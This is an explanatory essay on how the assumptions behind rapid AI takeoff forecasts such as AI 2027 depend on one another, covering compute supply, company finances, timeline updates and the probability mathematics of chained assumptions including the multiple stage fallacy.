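# How AI scenario assumptions depend on one another, and what a plateau in energy or chips does to a rapid-takeoff forecast

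## What a rapid-takeoff forecast assumes

A rapid-takeoff forecast predicts that AI will move from automating the work of AI researchers to outperforming human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks within months, or at most a few years. Forecasters call that period the takeoff. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. The story begins in mid-2025 with AI agents that often bungle their tasks. By early 2026, AI makes software research go 1.5 times as fast as it would with humans alone. AI takes over coding in early 2027, and by about the end of that year OpenBrain has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

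Most of the authors work at the AI Futures Project, a small research group that has since revised its forecast dates several times, first later and then earlier.

### Scenarios, forecasts and models

*AI 2027* is a scenario, a detailed and internally consistent story of how events could unfold. A forecast is a claim about probability, for example that a milestone has an even chance of arriving by 2030. A quantitative model is a set of equations that turns assumptions about inputs, such as the growth of chip supply, into dates. The same people often publish all three together, and readers then mistake a date in the story for a prediction.

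The title of *AI 2027* caused this confusion. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. A median here is the date by which a forecaster gives the event an even chance. It falls after the mode because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could take decades. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls a pre-publication median of around 2031 for broadly superhuman AI.

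The details of a scenario are less likely still. Lifland mentions the specific goals that the story gives its AIs, which the authors thought were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. The authors also did not update the story for every change in their estimates, because moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or making it half as fast, would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs many simulations, each with different parameter values. Data support some of those values, and the rest are intuitive guesses. The forecasters then use their judgment to adjust the model's output and make their forecast. In December 2025, Lifland set his median date for full coding automation about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data.

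Forecasters also separate timelines from takeoff speed. Timelines concern when a milestone arrives, and takeoff speed concerns how long the next ones take after that. The AI Futures Project uses four main milestones:

- Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
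- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence (ASI): an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Someone can expect AC in 2040 and ASI three months later without contradiction, but Lifland thinks that early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together. If automating coding needs little additional computing and research, the steps after it probably need little as well.

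### Compute, software efficiency and effective compute

AI companies use compute, or processing capacity, to train models, run them for customers and test research ideas. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) and hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to the figures in *AI 2027*, training GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 FLOP, nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3.

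A company can make a more capable model by using more compute or better methods. Software efficiency measures how much capability a given amount of training compute produces, relative to a base year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose a company trains this year's model with 4 times the compute of last year's, using new methods that need only a third as much compute to reach the same capability. Software efficiency has tripled, so effective compute has grown by 4 × 3 = 12 times. The new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute.

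The factors multiply, so modellers usually work with their logarithms, which add. A twelvefold increase is 1.08 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), of which hardware contributes 0.60 and software 0.48. If compute had stayed flat and software had still improved threefold, the company would have made a little under half as much progress on this scale.

Researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which require compute, known as experiment compute. If a company's hardware stops growing, its software progress may therefore slow as well. This matters especially because software accounts for the majority of the progress towards human-level AI in most of the AI Futures Project's simulations.

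### The chain of assumptions in *AI 2027*

Lifland describes the argument for superhuman AI in 2027 as having two steps. First, AI could fully automate coding by 2026 or early 2027, and then broadly superhuman AI could follow within months or a year. These steps depend on at least seven assumptions.

1. Investment continues. Companies keep finding the money for much larger data centres. Lifland does not expect the recent growth of investment to last beyond a few years unless AI has automated a good deal of work by then.
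2. Suppliers deliver the chips and the power. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has the world's stock of AI compute growing 2.25 times a year, or about tenfold by December 2027.
3. The leading company's share of that compute rises. The same forecast has the share growing 1.5 times a year. Together with the growth of the world's stock, this gives the leader about 40 times as much compute by the end of 2027.
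4. Software progress continues. Researchers go on finding more efficient methods even though the easier ideas go first.
5. AI automates coding. The original forecast extrapolated the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures: the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.
6. AI automates the rest of research. This takes what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results.
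7. Progress then accelerates. Better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and the gains outrun diminishing returns. If this happens with no growth in hardware at all, it is a software intelligence explosion.

The evidence for these links is uneven. Past trends support the ones about hardware, and the assumption that the leading companies' share of compute will rise has held up well so far. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, finds that these companies are expanding their compute faster than the industry as a whole. It expects their H100e capacity to grow about fourfold again in 2026.

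The date of coding automation is much more sensitive to judgment. Lifland's original model assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth of the time horizon, with each doubling taking as much effective compute as the one before, 45% to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking less, and 10% to something slower. With the other parameters at their medians, the model predicted a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than AC, in January 2027 under superexponential growth and in September 2028 under exponential growth. The choice between these two growth patterns therefore moved the date by 20 months, although the data provided little evidence for either.

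Acceleration after full automation is the hardest assumption to check in advance. In the takeoff model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one. In the median case of the December 2025 model, however, improvements in research taste alone do not produce ever-faster doublings, and the acceleration also depends on continued growth in compute.

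Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the chain contains a further assumption. Going from SAR to TED-AI may require data from fields outside AI research, and that data may be slow to collect however good the AI researchers are. The AI Futures Model treats this step as another AI research milestone. People with long timelines often reject that treatment, and evidence of faster AI research does little to settle the disagreement.

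### How the forecast has moved

The table gives the dates that the two longest-standing forecasters in the group have published since the December 2025 model.

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Little changed; even chance of SAR before 2029 | Little changed |
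| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The December 2025 model put full coding automation roughly three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*. If the gap is five years, the AI Futures Project attributes about two of them to a smaller speed-up of research before coding is fully automated, and about one to new estimates of other parameters. It attributes another year to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and another to counting experiment compute as an input, which the earlier model left out. Physical inputs thus account for a good part of the shift.

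In April the forecast dates moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for AC from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

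By August the group had grown uneasy about relying on time horizons, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AC. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20. The excess then grows from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which puts AC in spring 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which is some reassurance, although the same people chose the parameters for each.

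The group also compares events with the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The August update raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics are included and how they are averaged. Dividing the scenario's time from publication to a milestone by this pace gives a new date for the milestone. *AI 2027* appeared at 2025.25 and reaches coding automation at about 2027.0, 1.75 years later. At 75% of the pace, this takes 1.75 / 0.75 = 2.33 years, so coding automation arrives in mid-2027. At 60%, it arrives in early 2028. The method assumes a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of training compute and research staff to slow.

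The forecast then jumped in November. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR drew on extensive access to the company and estimated that its progress was about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. The August figure covered a much broader set of metrics, of which the uplift to software research was then among the furthest behind.

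In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In their supporting calculations, a straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives SAR by the end of 2027, and extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. When the authors keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027.

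These forecasts apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. A shortage of chips or electricity is not deliberate, so it could still make them wrong.

There are good reasons to treat the new dates as uncertain. They depend more on the METR report than on any other evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but gives SAR in 2027 a probability somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli doubts that AI labour explains most of the acceleration. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of an older model, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%. The survey covers a different company, so it cannot refute the estimate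 of 1.7 for Anthropic, but the gap between that figure and the survey's roughly 1.1 is large.

Tadepalli suspects that experiment compute accounts for much of the difference. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more hardware. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, experiment compute growing at twice its usual rate would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. If that is right, some of what looks like AI improving AI comes from more chips, and it would fade if the company stopped adding them. Two questions therefore matter for every date in the table. The first is which assumptions hold or fail together, so that doubt about one is also doubt about others. The second is how much the dates and the speed of takeoff would change if the supply of chips or power stopped growing.

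## Which assumptions depend on which

Two assumptions are dependent when learning that one is true changes the probability of the other. For example, if AI companies' revenue stopped growing next year, a forecaster should also expect fewer new data centres in 2029. Dependence can arise in at least five ways, and a forecaster needs to know which one applies to decide what else to revise when an assumption fails.

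### Five kinds of dependence

The simplest kind of dependence is causal. AI companies pay for data centres with revenue, or with money from investors who expect revenue, so lower revenue leads to less construction.

Two assumptions can also share a cause. A blockade of Taiwan would stop most new AI chips from reaching buyers and would probably frighten lenders. A forecaster who saw chip deliveries collapse for this reason should expect credit to tighten, but restoring credit would not restore chip deliveries.

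More capable AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. Because these links form a feedback loop, an error about any one of them spreads to the others and can grow with each cycle.

Some assumptions are linked by definition. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of training compute must also lower their estimate of effective compute, unless software improves more than expected. The August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model likewise uses a fixed formula to convert effective compute into a score on Epoch AI's capability index. Because the formula guarantees that the two measures agree within the model, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

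Finally, forecasters may estimate two assumptions from the same data. Kokotajlo's August forecast of coding automation needed both the current coding uplift and the rate at which it is rising, and surveys of Anthropic's staff informed both. Reported uplift went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. If staff exaggerate the excess by the same factor every time, the level is wrong but the doubling time is still right. If they exaggerate more as they come to like the tools more, both estimates are too high, and each makes the forecast date too early. Kokotajlo used more cautious values for both. Better data would remove this kind of dependence, because it comes from how the quantities are estimated rather than from a real link between them.

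### The links between the assumptions

The table shows how an increase in the item on the left directly affects each item along the top. Money means AI companies' revenue and outside investment. Chips and power, which were a single assumption in the chain behind *AI 2027*, have separate entries here. Automation covers both coding and the rest of AI research. Accelerating progress has no entry because it is a claim about the strength of the loop between software and automation.

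Each cell gives the sign of the effect, its usual delay and the quality of the evidence. "Good" means contracts, accounts or measurements show the link. "Fair" means the data fit other explanations too, or come from interested parties. "Weak" means the link rests mostly on judgment. Empty cells mark effects that are slight or run only through another column.

| More of this | Money | Chips | Power | Leader's share of compute | Software progress | Automation |
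|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | | + 1–3 years, good | + 2 years or more, fair | + months, good | | |
| Chips | + months, fair | | | − months, weak | + months, fair | + months, good |
| Power | ± a year or more, weak | + months, fair | | | | |
| Leader's share | + months, fair | | | | + months, fair | + months, good |
| Software progress | + months, fair | | | | | + months, good |
| Automation | + months, fair | + years, weak | | | + at once, fair | |

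The strongest links are from money to chips and from chips to more capable AI. Signed orders document the first link, and a long record of larger training runs producing better models supports the second. Automation does affect software progress, but the size of the effect is disputed, as the gap between METR's estimate for Anthropic and the OpenAI survey showed. Its effect on chip supply is weaker still, because AI has to design better chips or speed up factories before it can add to the stock of chips.

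Two entries have unusual signs. A chip shortage may raise the leader's share, because the richest company can outbid the others, and this would give the leader some protection from a plateau. The effect of power on money could be positive or negative. In *Tracking Trillions*, an analysis for Goldman Sachs, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) describe how investors could shrink or postpone their plans if enough data centres stall at once, because they begin to question whether revenue will arrive in time to justify the spending. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, also reports the opposite view, held by some experts, that bottlenecks help the boom by keeping capacity from outrunning demand. Lee and Greenbaum judged in May that conditions were slightly closer to mere delay than to a loss of confidence.

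The delays also mean that some failures spread faster than they can be repaired. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so a late power connection can reduce chip orders within the year. Investment in new sites takes much longer to produce usable power.

A few pairs of assumptions are close to independent. A crisis over Taiwan has almost nothing to do with how quickly software improvements get harder to find. A shortage of gas turbines can delay the AI that automates coding, but it is not evidence of how capable AI must be to do that. Yearly gains in chip performance are nearly independent of how the leading companies divide the chips among themselves. A forecaster can treat such pairs as separate over a year or two, but over a decade even weak links between them can have an effect.

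### The loop of revenue, investment and capability

The AI Futures Project's August model makes one part of the money loop explicit. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. So far, the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If revenue is R₀ when the index stands at E₀, then at index level E it is:

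R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

In August the frontier was at 161 and rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula gives tenfold revenue growth a year. If a shortage of compute halved the rise to 7.5 points, revenue would multiply by the square root of 10, or about 3.2, each year. The forecasters expect the relationship to weaken soon, and their median for current growth is five to seven times a year. Halving the pace of capability growth would reduce that to 2.2 to 2.6 times.

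The formula leaves out the share of compute a company uses to serve customers and its profit margin on that service. Both have affected past revenue, and the forecasters allow for them only through their choice of parameters. They also acknowledge that revenue might not grow exponentially even if both stayed constant.

It is also hard to tell whether revenue follows capability or adoption, because capability has risen over the same period as adoption. Revenue growth of "ten times per 15 points" of capability and "ten times per year" fit the recent past about equally well, but they give different forecasts for a plateau. If revenue follows capability, its growth slows as soon as the models stop improving quickly, but if it follows adoption, customers keep finding uses for existing models and revenue continues to pay for compute. Adoption has been fast. Anthropic had 950 business customers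 paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025, and its October 2026 share prospectus put the number at 11,900. But better models attracted many of those customers, so these figures can't show whether capability or adoption drives revenue.

The model also leaves out the part of the loop in which revenue affects compute. It uses revenue to estimate the capability level at which coding automation arrives, but it takes future compute from a projection made in advance. Each simulation therefore has the same supply of chips whether revenue grows slowly or quickly.

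Epoch AI closes the loop in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy. Investment buys compute and research, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and society reinvests part of the output in AI. Friction enters through adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion more expensive per chip. Epoch AI gives a general formula for these costs, and in its quadratic form it reduces to:

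spending = x + ax²/2

Here x is the amount of compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, a measures in years how hard it is to expand quickly, and spending is a multiple of what the existing stock would cost without friction. If a = 1, for example, adding an amount equal to the existing stock costs 1.5, and adding twice as much costs 4. Doubling the expansion therefore takes 2.7 times the spending, so each extra dollar of revenue buys less compute when the industry is growing fast. This weakens the loop when a rapid-takeoff forecast depends on it most.

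In *GATE*, a single planner makes the investment decisions to maximise the long-run consumption of a typical household. The model has no lenders who panic and no companies that go bankrupt. An optional extension lets beliefs about automation change with experience, and uncertainty should then reduce investment. Even with this extension, the model cannot represent a loss of confidence spreading from one company to another through contracts.

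### Shared financial exposure in 2026

Those contracts have become very large. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) summarises the prospectus Anthropic filed before offering shares to the public, which put revenue in the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.7 billion in the same period on computing and infrastructure for research and development. That is about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue, which shows how directly customers' payments fund the next generation of models.

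Anthropic's future spending is far less flexible than its income. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, about 70% of which ($441 billion) the company cannot cancel. Kahn puts future cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, and total commitments at up to $750 billion including chip leases. As of June, customers had committed only about $10.8 billion to Anthropic, roughly one-fortieth of the $441 billion it cannot cancel, and many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

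Tully reports that Anthropic has $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. Together these sums would cover about two-fifths of the commitments that Anthropic cannot cancel, and the rest would have to come from revenue, new investors or lenders.

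Fixed commitments change how the loop behaves in a slowdown. If revenue growth faltered, Anthropic would still receive the compute it had already ordered, and research could continue almost as before for a year or more. It would also still have to pay for that compute, so an eventual cut might be abrupt. Some contracts commit the parties to much less than their headline value. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing that describes an agreement for Anthropic to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in total. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment at any moment is less than $4 billion.

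Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has also taken on risks its customers used to bear. Its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* describes a guarantee of up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, is to build the campus, and OpenAI is to lease it for 20 years. With few exceptions, the campus may use only Nvidia hardware, and each generation of that hardware could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, starting in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028.

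Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia is backing the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. The difference may be small in a slump. The most likely reason for OpenAI to stop paying is weak demand for AI, which would also reduce what anyone else would pay for the buildings.

By November the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had reached $118 billion, although it had paid nothing under them by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is less than two quarters' profit at the rate of the quarter to October, when Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion. The amount looks manageable if profits stay at that level, but they come from the same demand whose failure would trigger the payments.

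Other arrangements spread the exposure further. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has announced nearly $50 billion of investments in leading AI companies and is working with investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for infrastructure. Nvidia has also given some large customers longer to pay, and its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. In the same quarter, its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly for memory, so memory makers in Asia now depend on the same AI revenue as landlords in Ohio.

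The contracts determine who loses money first when something goes wrong. Nscale, a British data-centre company, has a $44.6 billion agreement to supply Anthropic with compute. Bryant notes that if Nscale delivers late, Anthropic may be able to leave the agreement without paying. Nscale and its lenders would then bear the loss, but Anthropic would still lack the compute. Oracle, by contrast, may owe money to the financiers of a site in New Mexico even if it can postpone the rent. A fall in demand for AI could stop OpenAI from paying its rent, Nvidia from continuing to finance its customers, and SB Energy, which has no data centre in operation yet, from finding lenders. A forecaster who gave these outcomes separate odds would be treating one risk as if it were three.

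### Common shocks

Taiwan is the clearest case of a shared cause. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of its part of the AI chip market at about 90%. Buying Google's chips instead of Nvidia's gives little protection, because both rely on TSMC. The forecast expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 40 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2026 to 100 million a year later, which requires producing 60 million. If a blockade removed 90% of that production, the world would add 6 million and finish 2027 with about 46 million, though existing data centres would keep running.

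A blockade would also reverse some of the usual links between assumptions. The electricity shortage would ease even as progress slowed, because data centres would have power and space ready for chips that never arrived. Nvidia would lose most of its sales and could no longer support its customers' borrowing. South Korea is a separate point of failure, since SK Hynix supplies about 60% of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

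A credit squeeze would affect the inputs in a different order. Nvidia says that many AI companies and cloud providers are growing faster than their balance sheets can support, and in October Bryant said that borrowing costs were rising and lenders were more selective. Tighter credit would first stop new sites and their power supplies, especially those of inexperienced developers. TSMC's existing factories would keep running for a time, and chips might pile up before orders fell. Early signs of trouble in one input therefore imply different things for the others, depending on where the trouble began.

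### How independent is AI 2027's chip forecast?

Romeo Dean describes the estimates of chip production and distribution in his *Compute Forecast* as relatively informed and independent of the *AI 2027* story. The estimates of how companies use compute, how many AI researchers they run and what everything costs depend far more on rapid progress in capability. For example, the share of compute that the leading company uses for research experiments rises from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, because automated researchers have become plentiful and need experiments to run.

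The claim of independence is harder to accept. The production estimate appears to come from the supply side, and no AI milestone enters the calculation. Dean expects factories' raw capacity for advanced packaging and memory to double each year, then divides by 1.2 because the newer chips are harder to make, which gives annual growth by a factor of about 1.65. Multiplying this by 1.35 for better chip performance gives a figure close to the forecast's 2.25.

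However, the suppliers' plans depend on expected demand. TSMC was expanding packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year because it expected AI demand to grow by 50% a year, and SK Hynix had similar expectations for memory. The estimates of how compute is distributed depend explicitly on revenue. Dean forecasts that the leading company will build its own data centres once its annualised revenue reaches $50 billion at the end of 2026, and that Meta's share of the world's compute will fall because its AI revenue lags behind.

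In the forecast, spending on AI data centres rises from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. If spending stayed at $400 billion and hardware costs still fell as projected, production would be about 17 million H100e in 2026 instead of 25 million, and 24 million in 2027 instead of 60 million. The stock at the end of 2027 would be about 59 million instead of 100 million. By contrast, the one direct contribution from advanced AI, better chip designs in 2027, raises that year's average chip performance by only 9%.

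Dean's claim therefore holds in a narrow sense. The production forecast depends on customers continuing to pay much more for AI each year, but not on AI automating research. So far customers have kept paying more. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $46 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia predicted revenue growth of about 70% in its next fiscal year and said that supply, not demand, was limiting growth.

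When demand for chips exceeds supply, shipments equal what factories and their suppliers can deliver. Demand could then fall somewhat without Nvidia shipping fewer chips, but once orders dropped below capacity, any further fall would reduce shipments by the same amount. In data from the boom years alone, chip supply would therefore look almost independent of AI revenue.

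## Combining the probabilities of dependent assumptions

A forecaster who has put a probability on each link in a chain still needs the probability that all the links hold. For two assumptions A and B, that is P(A) × P(B | A), where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A holds. With more assumptions, each new factor takes all the earlier successes as given:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C)

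This is the chain rule, and it holds however the assumptions are related. Multiplying the plain probabilities, P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D), is valid only when the assumptions are independent, so that the earlier assumptions coming true doesn't change the probabilities of the later ones.

Without knowing anything about the dependence, a forecaster can still put limits on the answer. The Fréchet bounds, which carry the name of the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, apply to any n assumptions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

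max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The upper bound is the probability of the least likely assumption, because the assumptions cannot all hold more often than that one does. The lower bound is the worst case, in which no two assumptions ever fail together, so the chance that at least one fails is the sum of their separate chances of failing. If that sum reaches 100%, the assumptions may never all hold together.

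### Five assumptions at 70%

Suppose a forecast needs five assumptions to hold, and each has a probability of 70%. If they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they may depend on one another, it could be anywhere from zero to 70%. The lower Fréchet bound is zero because the chances of failure add up to 150%, and the upper bound is 70% because all five can't be more likely to hold than any one of them. We therefore can't tell from the five estimates alone whether the forecast is impossible or probable. Higher probabilities narrow the range, so five assumptions at 90% each give between 50% and 90%.

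The joint probability can be near the bottom of the range only if the assumptions make each other less likely, for example because they compete for the same money. The assumptions in a rapid-takeoff forecast mostly make each other more likely, which suggests a joint probability in the upper part of the range.

A common cause makes this concrete. Let there be a 70% chance that demand for AI stays strong. If it does, each assumption holds with probability 90%, independently of the others. If it does not, each holds with probability 23.3%. Each assumption still has an overall probability of 70%, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.70. The probability that all five hold is now:

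0.7 × 0.9⁵ + 0.3 × 0.233⁵ = 0.41

The chain rule gives the same result one step at a time: 0.70 × 0.83 × 0.88 × 0.90 × 0.90. The later factors are higher because each success is evidence that demand is strong. The first success raises the probability of strong demand from 70% to 90%.

When one assumption fails, the others also become less likely to hold. The probability of strong demand drops to 0.7 × 0.1 / 0.3, or 23%. Each of the other assumptions then holds with probability 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 39%.

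| | Independent | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five hold | 17% | 41% |
| All five fail | 0.2% | 8% |
| Another holds, after one has held | 70% | 83% |
| Another holds, after one has failed | 70% | 39% |

On average, 3.5 of the five assumptions hold in both columns. Dependence makes it more likely that all or none of them will hold, so it raises the forecast's probability while no assumption has failed and lowers it sharply once one has. A forecaster who cites the links between assumptions to defend a high joint probability must also accept a large downward revision when chips or power stop growing.

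The size of the drop depends on why the chip assumption failed. The 39% applies when the forecaster knows only that it failed. If chip deliveries fell because customers had stopped paying for AI, weak demand would be certain and the probabilities of the other assumptions would drop to 23%. If an earthquake had damaged the factories, the failure would be almost no evidence about demand, and the other probabilities could stay near 70% except where the assumptions require the chips themselves.

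### A forecast of 0.4%

The best-known attempt to multiply out such a chain for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in the foundation Open Philanthropy's contest for arguments about the future of AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This is a higher bar than TED-AI, which covers only cognitive tasks and has no limit on cost. They split the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

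| Step, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
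| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of enough wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) at 51% and the chance of enough power at 57%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 29%, but they use 46% because the two are linked. Given the individual probabilities, the chance of both could be anywhere from 8% to 51% (the Fréchet bounds), so 46% is close to the maximum. It implies that the chance of enough power is 90% if there are enough wafers (0.46 / 0.51) and only 22% if there aren't. A link this strong is reasonable over twenty years, because the same customers pay for both. Over two or three years it would be much too strong, since factories can fill with chips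 before a grid connection is approved.

The final figure is extremely sensitive to the individual estimates. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. Ten steps at 80% each would give 11%, and ten at 90% would give 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that reaching even 10% would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether 80% is unreasonable for a typical step. The short deadline also explains much of the low figure, since they give 41% for the same milestone by 2100.

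### The multiple stage fallacy

The standard objection to such estimates predates this one. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass, gave each one 50%, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

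Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, finds three errors behind results like this. People multiply unconditional probabilities where they need conditional ones. They overlook alternative routes, so they list stages that are not necessary. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look improbable, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage.

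A forecaster can know about the first error and still make it. Yudkowsky argues that someone who only imagines that Trump has won the early stages will revise their beliefs less than someone who has watched it happen. In the common-cause example, the correct probabilities for the four assumptions after the first are 83%, 88%, 90% and 90%. A forecaster who remembers to condition on the earlier assumptions but raises each probability only to 75% gets a joint probability of 22%, about half the correct 41%.

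Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use conditional probabilities, so they avoid the formal mistake, but they may not have conditioned fully. Their 30% chance of derailment by war depends heavily on Taiwan's current role in chip production. Yet that step assumes chip production has already grown massively, and much of the new capacity would probably be outside Taiwan. Regulation strict enough to derail AI would also tend to slow progress on algorithms and the building of chip factories. Such regulation is therefore less likely in a world on course to pass the first five steps than it looks from today.

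The charge about alternative routes is stronger. Much better algorithms would reduce the chips and power that AI needs, so a shortfall at the fifth step need not rule out the outcome. Either of the two factors of effective compute can likewise make up for a shortfall in the other. Suppose a total is the sum of five independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around its average. The total has a 50% chance of exceeding its average, but the chance that all five quantities exceed theirs is about 3%. Requiring all five to succeed is therefore a much stricter condition than requiring the total to be high enough.

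The list also includes five events that could derail progress but has no separate entry for events that could speed it up, such as a race between governments. If there were a 3% chance that such an event brought transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise have missed that date, the total would rise from 0.4% to 3.4%. The 0.4% estimate is therefore fragile, because people can reasonably disagree about a 3% chance of a surprise, and that chance is much larger than the total from the table.

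Multiplying probabilities is not in itself a fallacy. Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that two cases are too few to show that the method does more harm than good. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions into stages.

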